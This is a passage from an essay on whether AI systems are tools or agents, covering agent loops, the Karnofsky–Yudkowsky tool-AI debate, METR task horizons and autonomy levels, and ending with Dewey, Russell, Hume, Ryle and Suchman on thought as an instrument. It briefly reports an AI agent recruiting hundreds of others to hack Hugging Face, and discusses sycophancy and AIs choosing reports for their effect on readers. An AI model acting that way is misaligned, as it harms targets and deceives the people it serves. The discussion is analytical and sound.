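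Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, proposed a measure for systems that have explicit beliefs and preferences. On their account, an agent's actions must follow rationally from its beliefs and preferences, and an observer must be able to trace the actions back to them. They measured agency by empowerment, which is the most information that a system's actions could carry about what it expects to observe next. Empowerment is 1 bit if two actions lead reliably to two different observations, and 0 if the system expects to observe the same thing whatever it does. In a simple maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, they changed the system's model of the maze to produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency.

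Empowerment reflects the idea that an agent must be able to make a difference. But it measures the options a system thinks it has, not how well it chooses among them. A person tied to a chair has very few options and knows it, yet she is no less an agent in the sense most philosophers care about. Wilson and colleagues' measure is also much easier to apply to a system whose designers built in separate beliefs and preferences than to a language model, where researchers first have to find them.

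Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goal-directedness in both a language model's behaviour and its internal states. They had the model find its way across a grid to a goal, and compared its moves with the best possible ones while varying the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the kind of goal. The model did worse on harder grids, as expected, but still did well when they changed a grid without making it harder. Inside the model they found a rough map that included its own position and the goal's location, and its moves mostly agreed with that map. As the model reasoned, its internal states shifted from information about the map towards the choice of the next move.

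This is better evidence of goal-directedness than success on the grid alone, because a model could reach the goal by following a memorised route. Arghal and colleagues concluded that researchers need to examine a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. A stronger test would be to change the goal's location on the internal map without changing the grid, and see whether the model heads for the new location. If it did, that would show that the map guides its moves. It would not by itself show that the model is an agent, since a thermostat also adjusts to a new target when somebody turns the dial.

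## AI models as tools and as agents

The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested could cross a grid because other software showed it the grid and carried out its moves. The same model, with the same weights (the numbers set by training), could also have answered a history question and stopped. People who argue about whether AI is a tool or an agent are often thinking of different uses.

### From a single answer to a standing goal

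Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a language model why her pages load slowly. The model calculates how likely each next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. She gets a list of common causes, such as oversized photographs. Her shop doesn't change unless she acts on the list, and the model keeps nothing from the exchange. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) calls a model used this way a stateless inference engine.

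In most such systems, memory consists of text notes on earlier exchanges, which other software saves and adds to the next input. The model's weights stay the same. When the owner reports the next day that smaller photographs made no difference, the model can use the notes to suggest something else. Two copies with identical weights may behave differently because their notes differ. Mistakes in the notes also carry over. If the notes wrongly record that she has already checked her database, the model may never suggest checking it.

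Software tools let the system get information that was not in its training text. For example, the model can request a measurement of a page's load time and receive a result of six seconds. If the owner has only let the system read her site, it can only advise her. The same model can fix the problem or take the shop offline if she has let it edit the site.

When the system runs in a loop, it compresses the photographs, measures again and, when the page still takes five seconds, turns to the database. Foster contrasts this with a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired state. The operator runs unattended, like a thermostat, but a developer has already specified which corrections it will apply. Nobody wrote down the loop's steps, and the plan did not exist until the owner made her request. Foster accepts that the model itself is a fixed function while in use.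 For him, the novelty is that designers no longer have to list the possible behaviours or describe the task in advance.

Long loops are also more likely to fail because of a mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, a 100-step job has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of success. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, that chance rises to about 90%. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* includes detecting and correcting errors among the abilities that distinguish an agent such as Co-Scientist, the company's research system, from a chatbot that answers queries.

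The owner can also replace her request with a standing goal, such as keeping every page's load time under two seconds. A timer then starts the loop each hour, and the system has to judge whether to do anything. Rebuilding the database during her biggest sale of the year would be a bad idea even if it worked. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls judging whether to act the activation problem. He argues that current abilities do not solve it, since a request, an event or a schedule still starts most systems.

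His example is a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning should normally come first. But if the family messages say that a child is on the way to hospital, they should come first. The assistant cannot work out the right order without knowing what matters to its user.

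### The model or the whole assembly

The standing goal in this example is one line of text. If someone replaces it, the same weights will serve the new goal. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights, and one copy may bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller. It makes more sense to count these two copies as separate agents, each consisting of the running copy together with its notes, goal, tools and permissions. If the weights were the agent, a single agent would be trying to get both a lower price and a higher one.

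Replacing the model leads to the same conclusion. If a supplier swaps it for a newer one, the notes and the goal remain and the job continues. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more models. For Ferreira, a system with a model, memory, tools and plans is an agent only if the way these parts are organised keeps its behaviour directed at an aim.

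The weights are still the most important part. The same loop with a much weaker model would achieve very little, and the system's honesty and carefulness depend largely on how developers trained the model. Training is also the main source of any ability to adapt to changed consequences while the weights stay frozen, which is the ability Kenton and colleagues test for. Even so, the rest of the assembly can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. We can describe a model's general tendencies without specifying an assembly, but we have to specify one to say what a system is trying to do.

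*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. When a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, the chatbot is both the person's tool and the specialist's user.

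An AI agent's goal may not come directly from a human. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and they adopted it. Levine thinks the old objection that software has no goals is right about calculators and compilers. But he points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

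### Karnofsky's tool AI

Years before such loops were common, people argued about whether advanced AI would have to act at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the dangers of AI. The institute expected a superhuman AI to pursue some goal with enormous power, and hoped to work out how to give it a safe goal. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most suitable experts had checked its design. He thought it would be safer to build AI that did not pursue a goal.

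Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then displays that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what the program does with the result, so he expected that most advanced AI could run as a tool. Such a program would have no reason to trick its user, because its instructions don't tell it to bring anything about in the world.

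Karnofsky also answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some, and people could let it do more of the collecting once they saw that this was safe. If a tool improved its own code, it could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Some people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought security measures were the right response, because anyone so reckless was unlikely to use the institute's safety theories.

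Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. If someone asks why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Its designers would then want it to explain itself in terms people can understand, but a program that does this well has to model its readers and choose its words for their effect.

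Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example of what could go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it tells him, accurately, that he will soon die whatever he does. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This problem arises only if the program chooses its report based on the effects the report will have. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to choose a route by its expected results, but not to choose the wording of its report that way. Modern chatbots are somewhat closer to what Yudkowsky feared, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so this training can reward flattery.

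The danger is smaller when an answer is easy to check. Levine notes that AI systems now often produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so a mathematician does not have to trust the model to know that a proof is valid.

Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice. He argued that people notice programs that talk to them and forget about the others. A car applies stability control without waiting for the driver's permission, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds.

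### Branwen's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen developed a more general argument, part of which is economic, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Suppose software takes one minute to prepare a decision and a person takes nine minutes to approve it. Making the software ten times as fast cuts the total only from 10 minutes to 9.1, whereas also dropping the approval would cut it to six seconds. As software improves, human approval accounts for a growing share of the delay, and companies that do without it gain an advantage over their competitors.

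Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend its computation should learn more than one that only receives what people give it. If so, tool AI would fall behind agents first in speed and then in accuracy, and even users who wanted only good advice would have a reason to prefer an agent.

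The first chatbots looked more like what Karnofsky had proposed. According to Levine, they responded to a prompt and then stopped, but their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which is roughly the kind of learning that Branwen expected to favour agents.

### How much the systems now do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that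 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27 hours refers to human working time, and the model may finish much sooner. The exact figure is also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

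Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a program cannot easily check whether an attempt succeeded.

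People also delegate more to AI than they used to. AI writes 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

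Google DeepMind also reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview published on 29 November in which the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, meaning that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI can contribute a great deal to work that people still direct, but his claim fits awkwardly with the October report because a major contribution should eventually speed up progress.

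Branwen correctly predicted where the technology was heading. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could run in a tool mode, since developers can still leave out the software that carries out a model's instructions, but he was too optimistic in expecting this to be the normal way of using it. Still, humans have stayed involved longer than one would expect from the economic argument alone, at least in programming at Google DeepMind.

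A person can be involved in an agent's work without controlling it. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that an agent adding a feature to a program also decides how long to keep users' data and whether to write personal details to the logs. When a developer approves the whole change, perhaps nobody has made these choices deliberately.

### Cultural technology, normal technology or agent

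In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that it is a mistake to see large models as agents. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A language model condenses what huge numbers of people have written, much as a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. This resembles Gregory's idea of potential intelligence, with a vast store of text in place of a pair of blades.

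The comparison works well for the shop owner's single answer, which draws on what other people have written about slow websites. It works less well for the loop, because nobody had recorded how long her pages took to load until the system measured them. A social technology can also be an agent. A company is a social technology, but it makes plans, signs contracts and changes course when its plans fail. List and Pettit have argued on similar grounds that some organisations are agents.

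In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and described it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expected its economic effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly even when the methods improve quickly. METR's results do not refute this forecast, since doing well on test tasks is different from changing how companies work. They also expected a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, including specifying tasks and monitoring results. Their description of AI as a tool is mainly a claim about who is in charge. Google DeepMind's 88% supports that claim, although it would be harder to defend if most changes went through without anyone looking at them.

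The historian Yuval Noah Harari claims that AI is an agent, not a tool. In *Nexus* (2024), he points out that a knife or a bomb does not decide whom to kill, while AI can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. This is an important difference between a knife and a language model running in a loop. But "AI" also includes Google Maps and a model that answers one question, and an agent can still be someone's tool, as a guide dog is. Harari's claim applies best to systems that their users no longer meaningfully direct.

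Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also worries about AI agents, and his remedy descends from Karnofsky's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with co-authors, proposes Scientist AI, a capable system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, expressing its uncertainty as probabilities.

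Such a system could help scientists, and it could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause serious harm. If the highest acceptable risk were 1 in 10,000, the guardrail would block an action that Scientist AI estimated to have a 1 in 1,000 risk.

The proposal partly answers Yudkowsky's objection about reports. Developers would train Scientist AI to give accurate probabilities and would not reward it for what people did after reading them, so training should not favour manipulative answers. Branwen's objection is harder to answer. Anyone with an excellent predictor can ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. This would make the predictor part of an agent, just as developers turned text predictors into agents by adding memory, tools and a loop. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail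 is more promising, because it would not have to outperform agents at their own tasks. But it would still add some delay, and a company in a hurry might switch it off.

### Degrees of autonomy

Feng and colleagues replace the choice between tool and agent with five levels of autonomy, each defined by the user's role. The table applies these levels to the online shop.

| Level | User's role | How the owner and the system deal with the slow pages |
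|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the work and asks for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the planning and the work, and she can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and does the work, and asks for her advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The system asks her only when it is stuck or before a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The system does everything, and she can watch or switch it off |

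They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, and a very capable model can run at level 1. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the available tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. Giving it many tools but having it keep asking for feedback would raise its agency and lower its autonomy.

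Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and OpenAI's Operator at level 2. They describe Copilot as staying in the background until the user types a prompt or some code, then offering help. The user decides what needs doing and in what order. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, could use its own web browser for tasks such as ordering groceries. The user could take over the browser at any point, and had to for steps such as logging in. Microsoft has since added agents to Copilot-branded products, so a level based on one way of using a product may not fit everything sold under the same brand.

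If we extend the scale to simpler devices, a calculator is at level 1 and a thermostat is at level 5, because the thermostat's owner sets the dial and then leaves it alone. The scale measures how much control a user has handed over to a system, which helps in deciding who should monitor it. It does not indicate how intelligent the system is or whether it is an agent.

A system can also do much unattended without making the final decision. One of the philosophical works that Cheong and colleagues reviewed distinguishes technical autonomy from decisional autonomy. If the shop owner's system investigates all night and leaves her a list of possible repairs, it has technical but not decisional autonomy. The system is close to Karnofsky's tool, except that it chooses its own steps while gathering information.

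### Means chosen at run time

Short definitions of "agent" often include too much or too little. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which seems to include a dishwasher. They also quote Anthropic's, which requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. That excludes the dishwasher, but also a robot that learned to act without a language model.

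*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and track the state of its environment between interactions. Systems that qualify are then rated on five dimensions, including autonomy and the ability to learn. A thermostat does not qualify because it makes no plans. The model that gives the shop owner a single answer meets none of the requirements, but it could meet all three with memory, editing tools and a loop.

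Two working definitions from 2026 describe in more detail how an agent produces its behaviour. Foster defines an agent as a persistent system that pursues goals by generating courses of action as it runs, with limited resources and in surroundings that nobody has fully specified. Ferreira requires at least some degree of perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraints and feedback. Both definitions would exclude a calculator, but they seem to classify a Go program that learns by playing itself differently. Ferreira gives a self-play game program as an example of an autonomous agent. The Go program finds moves that no designer listed, but only within one game with fixed rules, so it lacks the open-ended surroundings that Foster has in mind.

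Ferreira calls an agent delegated if it has a mandate, meaning that someone has authorised it to act on their behalf and can withdraw that authorisation. Otherwise the agent is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside. By this definition, a coding agent that works all night for a developer is delegated, however little supervision it has, while Feng and colleagues might put it at level 4 or 5.

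The person who holds the mandate may not be the one who can turn the system off. If the shop owner rents her agent from a software company, she can withdraw its authority to change her website, but perhaps only the company can shut it down. Ferreira therefore argues that every agent, delegated or autonomous, should have an identifiable owner with an effective way to stop it.

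## Thought as an instrument of action

The owner of an AI agent decides what she wants, and the agent works out how to get it. Some philosophers have described the human mind similarly, with desires setting a person's goals and thinking serving as the tool for reaching them. If they are right, intelligence is a tool, and agency belongs to whatever uses it.

The American philosopher John Dewey is the best-known defender of the idea that thinking is an instrument. In the introduction to *Essays in Experimental Logic* (Dewey, 1916), he argued that people think in order to control their surroundings, and that philosophers, who think for a living, overestimate how much of life consists of thinking. Dewey held that thinking starts with conflicts between things a person is inclined to do. A thirsty person who drinks a glass of water barely attends to the water, but if it smells odd, she is inclined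 both to drink it and to pour it away.

### Getting to 124th Street

*How We Think* (Dewey, 1910), an earlier book, takes an example almost word for word from a student's class paper. The student was on 16th Street in New York when she saw a clock showing 12.20 and remembered an appointment at 124th Street at one o'clock. Dewey found five steps in what followed.

1. The situation becomes unsettled. The student cannot simply carry on, because she may be late.
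2. She works out what the problem is. The journey down by streetcar took an hour and she has 40 minutes, so the same route back would make her 20 minutes late.
3. She thinks of possible solutions, or hypotheses. She could take an express train on the subway, or the elevated railway.
4. She reasons about what each would involve. The subway will help only if there is a station nearby, since looking for one could use up the time it saves. There is an elevated line within two blocks, but its station might be several blocks further on. The subway is faster and stops closer to where she is going.
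5. She tests her choice by acting on it. She takes the subway and arrives by one o'clock.

Dewey kept much the same pattern in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), but he stressed that the situation is unsettled as well as the person in it. When a fire alarm goes off in a crowded hall, the exits stay where they are, but whether everyone will get out is undecided. Someone who panics in a quiet hall has a doubt that matches nothing in the situation, and Dewey regarded such doubt as a disorder. Brown argues in *The Concept of “Situation” in John Dewey’s Logic and Philosophy of Science* that scholars have misunderstood this idea since Dewey's own time.

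The student's test was weak, because arriving on time showed that the subway was fast enough, but not that the elevated railway would have been too slow. Another student's paper in *How We Think* describes a better test. This student washed some tumblers in hot soapy water and stood them upside down on a plate. Bubbles came out from under the rims and then went back in. He guessed that cold air had got into the tumblers on the way to the plate and had expanded as the glass warmed it. So he took out several more, shaking some to let cold air in and holding others mouth down to keep it out. Bubbles appeared outside every tumbler in the first group and none in the second. When he put a cup of ice on a tumbler that was still bubbling, the bubbles soon went back under the rim.

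For Dewey, handling the tumblers was literally part of working out the answer. He wrote that hands, feet and apparatus are as much a part of thinking as changes in the brain, which anticipated the idea of the extended mind by about eighty years. In his view, a physical act is part of thinking because of the purpose it serves in an inquiry.

Not all thinking solves a practical problem. A third student wondered about a white pole that stuck out almost horizontally from the ferry he took every day. It looked like a flagpole, but it had no rope or pulley, and the boat flew its flags elsewhere. He decided it showed the pilot which way the boat was pointing. Knowing this did not help him cross the river. Dewey could say that the conflict was between a belief and facts that did not fit it, and that specialists such as mathematicians work mainly on such conflicts. Their results then become instruments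 for everyone else. Dewey also thought reflection might be far more valuable for enriching later experience than for the control it gives, so he did not regard thinking as merely useful.

Dewey compared the concepts an inquiry produces to tools. Farmers ploughed with branches before they had metal, but people judge a steel plough by how well it works, not by how closely it resembles a branch. Dewey argued that people should judge the terms of mathematics the same way, and that these terms are human products but no more imaginary than a reaping machine. A doctor's knowledge of symptoms is another set of such tools, which earlier doctors made and which she can use without repeating their work. Gregory later called such stored solutions potential intelligence.

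### Russell's cup of coffee

The idea that concepts are tools can lead people to conclude that a true belief is just one that works. Bertrand Russell thought Dewey had drawn this conclusion. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (Russell, 1945), he called Dewey the leading living philosopher of America and agreed with most of his opinions, but rejected his attempt to replace truth with inquiry.

Dewey defined inquiry as the controlled transformation of an unsettled situation into a unified whole. Russell pointed out that this also describes a sergeant drilling recruits and a bricklayer with a heap of bricks. Dewey could not give the answer most people would give, that inquiry differs because it aims at truth. He approved of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's definition of truth as the opinion that all investigators will eventually share, and since that definition depends on inquiry,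 using truth to define inquiry would be circular.

Russell gave the example of being asked whether you had coffee this morning. Ordinarily, you would try to remember. Russell claimed that a follower of Dewey would instead have to believe first that he had coffee, then that he had not, and see which belief had the more satisfactory consequences. The follower would also need to know what those consequences were, and could test his beliefs about them only by looking at further consequences.

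Russell saw the same mistake in the case of a general who receives reports that the enemy is preparing to attack. We would ordinarily call the reports true if the enemy is preparing to attack, even if the general then loses the battle. Russell thought Dewey would have to wait for the outcome of the battle. Russell also worried about the political effects of this view. If a belief about the past is good or bad because of its future effects, people with enough power could arrange society so that it was advantageous to deny that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Latinov (2025), in *Bertrand Russell and the Ethics of Truth*, follows this line of criticism as far as George Orwell, whose novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts a government that falsifies its own records of the past.

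Dewey had already replied to similar criticisms from Russell in 1941. He mainly argued that a solution has to satisfy the conditions of the problem, and that the thinker's own satisfaction is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) quotes his comparison with a key, which has to meet the conditions that a lock imposes. He had made a similar point in 1916 about a reviewer who took him to mean that a plan is correct if it is useful for our need. He wrote that a person often needs to investigate.

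This answers the coffee example well. The question was what you drank, so a used cup in the sink is relevant and your contentment is not. The general can likewise check a report by sending another plane, long before either side has won.

Dewey's reply is less successful on truth. He reserved the words "true" and "false" for judgements that close an inquiry, and treated the propositions people use along the way as more or less relevant proposals. But suppose the clock on 16th Street was five minutes slow, and the subway was so quick that the student still arrived on time. Her belief that it was 12.20 was reasonable and she acted on it successfully, yet it was false. Dewey could say that further inquiry would have exposed the error, which is probably right, but only because the time was not really 12.20. The philosopher W. V. Quine concluded that Dewey had chosen to avoid the word "true" and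 "limp along with warranted belief".

Dewey's account of thinking does not depend on his account of truth. Someone can agree that people think in order to get out of trouble, and add that they usually succeed by getting right the facts that were already there. Russell also connected belief closely with action. In one of his examples, a man going downstairs thinks he has reached the bottom when there is another step, and comes down with a bump. His muscles were ready for level ground, and Russell counted this as a false belief even though the man had not put it into words. But for Russell, the extra step made the belief false, and the bump was only how the man found out.

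### Tools that made the mind

Other writers have called thought a tool in a quite different sense. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson argued that intelligence evolved for making things, above all tools for making other tools, and suggested that our species should be called *Homo faber*, "man the maker", instead of *Homo sapiens*. An animal that acts on instinct uses instruments that are part of its body, such as claws, which work well from the start but have only a few uses. A manufactured tool is clumsier, but people can make it from almost anything and adapt it to almost any purpose.

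Bergson concluded that the intellect is good at handling solid, separate objects but bad at understanding life and change, because it breaks continuous movement into a series of still pictures, as a film camera does. This conclusion does not follow from his claim about evolution. Hands probably owe much of their shape to climbing and grasping, yet people use them to play the piano. His history may also be wrong. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey observed that great apes seem much cleverer than finding food requires, and proposed that intelligence evolved mainly for dealing with other members of the group. Even if we knew what thinking evolved for, that would not show whether something else in a person uses it.

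The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied how individual children develop, argued in the 1920s and 1930s that words and other signs are psychological tools. Unlike a hammer, which changes the nail, a sign changes the behaviour of the person who uses it. Someone who ties a knot in a handkerchief to remember an errand, for example, is using the knot to influence what she does later.

His colleague Aleksei Leontiev tested this with a game in which people answered questions about the colours of things, without naming two forbidden colours or using any colour twice. In one version they could use coloured cards to keep track. The cards hardly helped children of 5 and 6, who averaged 3.9 errors without them and 3.6 with them. Children aged 10 to 13 went from 3.1 errors without the cards to 0.3 with them. Adults averaged only 1.4 errors without the cards and 0.6 with them. Vygotsky thought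 that young children do not yet know how to use a sign, older children can use one that they can see, and adults have learned to supply their own. Each group had only seven or eight people, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits his explanation.

Norman points out that a checklist changes a pilot's task but not her memory. Leontiev's older subjects, however, had apparently changed along with their task, because they had made a habit of reminding themselves, so an external tool had become part of how they thought.

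Vygotsky also described a boy of five and a half who was drawing a tram when the point of his pencil broke. He pressed harder, but it left only a colourless groove. He muttered "It's broken", put the pencil down, picked up some watercolours and painted a tram that had broken down in an accident. The remark seems to have changed both what he was trying to draw and how he drew it, though he may have changed his mind first and spoken afterwards.

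### Reason as a gun for hire

The idea that thinking is a tool that serves our desires comes mainly from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought reason can discover what is true and what leads to what, but cannot by itself make anyone want anything. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

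Hume did allow reason some influence on desire. A person who wants a piece of fruit because she expects it to taste good will stop wanting it when she learns that it doesn't. But reason has only corrected her belief about the fruit, and she still wants something nice to eat.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, took the same position in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He called reason "a gun for hire" that can serve any goal, good or bad. In his view, people can use reason to work out how to reach a goal, but not to decide which goal to pursue.

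Although Dewey called thinking instrumental, he disagreed with this group about ends. According to *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel told his students that Dewey took up logic to find a remedy for the chaos in moral and social thought. A method that could only find means to whatever people already wanted would have done little to remedy that chaos.

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that people cannot settle what an end is worth before they look at the means. He illustrated this with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners find that roast pork is delicious. From then on, whenever they want pork, they burn down a house with pigs in it. The story is funny because no sensible person would value the pork so highly after considering the loss of the house. If every train had been full, the student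 on 16th Street might have reconsidered her own end, asking whether she really had to be there by one o'clock and telephoning to postpone.

Hume's defenders can reply that the villagers also wanted somewhere to live. On this view, the villagers saw by reasoning that two of their desires conflicted, and they acted on the stronger one. Häggström answers Müller and Cannon in much the same way, arguing that any machine that gives up a goal must have been serving a deeper one.

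The reply works for the pork example because nearly everyone would rather have a house. It works less well when a person does not know how much she wants each thing. Suppose she has to choose between a job she has always hoped for and living near a parent who is ill. She may have no settled preference. She comes to care more about one life as she imagines each in detail, and she may imagine them carefully or carelessly. Hume could say that her passions changed and that reason only helped her imagine the options. But if a desire can be better or worse depending on how well someone thought about it, then reasoning does more than find ways to satisfy desires.

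Simon had described something similar in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Each patch of paint on a canvas can suggest new ideas to the painter, so her goals change as the picture does. He thought city planners could also work without fixed final goals. This is hard to reconcile with his view of reason as a gun for hire, unless the new goals come from somewhere other than reason.

Ordinary tools can change what people want as well. Someone who buys a camera for a holiday may become interested in photographing birds, but the camera does not give her a reason to prefer birds to buildings. She can find reasons by deliberating, and then examine whether they are good. If Dewey is right about this, thinking is an unusual tool, because people also use it to decide what purposes it should serve.

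### Ryle's regress

Using any tool well takes some intelligence. A tailor has to choose the right scissors and notice when they are not cutting cleanly. If thinking is a tool, something must use it well too, and it is not obvious what. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a related problem for the view that an action is intelligent only if the agent first thinks about how to do it.

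1. Suppose that every intelligent action needs some intelligent thinking beforehand.
2. Thinking is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly. The student could have set off for the subway without wondering where the station was.
3. So her thinking would need some earlier thinking about how to think.
4. That would need earlier thinking in turn, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start.

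Ryle concluded that people can act intelligently without planning first. A witty person can make good jokes without being able to state the rules for a good joke, and her intelligence is in how she tells them.

This argument does not apply to Dewey's theory because he never claimed that all intelligent action begins with thinking. On his account, people mostly rely on habit and stop to think when habit fails. Some habits result from earlier thinking, such as a doctor's ability to spot a symptom quickly.

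In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that Ryle's regress does not arise, even if skill consists of knowing facts. Someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, without first having to consider that fact. They seem right that people can apply knowledge without stopping to think about it. This helps the view that skill is a kind of factual knowledge, but not the view that thinking must come before acting, because the person opens the door without thinking first.

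Jerry Fodor gave a different answer in 1968, based on computers. A program can break a task into simpler instructions, and break those down again, until it reaches operations, such as switching a transistor, that the machine carries out without having to work out how. The regress therefore ends in steps that take no intelligence. This is a good reply to step 3, but it does not support the idea of a separate user. If unintelligent steps can add up to intelligent behaviour because of how they are organised, nobody has to put them to use.

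AlphaGo combines the two kinds of ability. Its search resembles deliberation, but there are far too many moves to try them all, so the search relies on a purely reactive policy network to suggest which ones to examine. People also seem to need a skill like this to know which possibilities to consider and when further thought isn't worth the effort.

### Plans in a canoe

Ryle was writing about people, but AI researchers faced a practical version of the same issue. For decades many of them designed programs that made a plan and then carried it out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, criticised this approach in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987).

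She filmed pairs of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers assumed that users follow a plan, which the machine could identify from what they did. But the machine could detect only a few things, such as which buttons they pressed. It could not hear them telling each other that they were confused. Sometimes a pair did what the system expected for the wrong reason, and the system moved on to the next instruction as if they had understood. The misunderstanding became apparent only later, when nothing made sense to them any more.

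Suchman also gave the example of a canoeist about to run rapids. The canoeist might sit above the falls and plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then move hard to the right. Once in the water, she has to respond to the current with whatever skill she has, and she may abandon the plan altogether. The plan is still worth making because it puts her in a good position to use that skill. Suchman therefore described plans as resources for action, and denied that they control its course in any strong sense.

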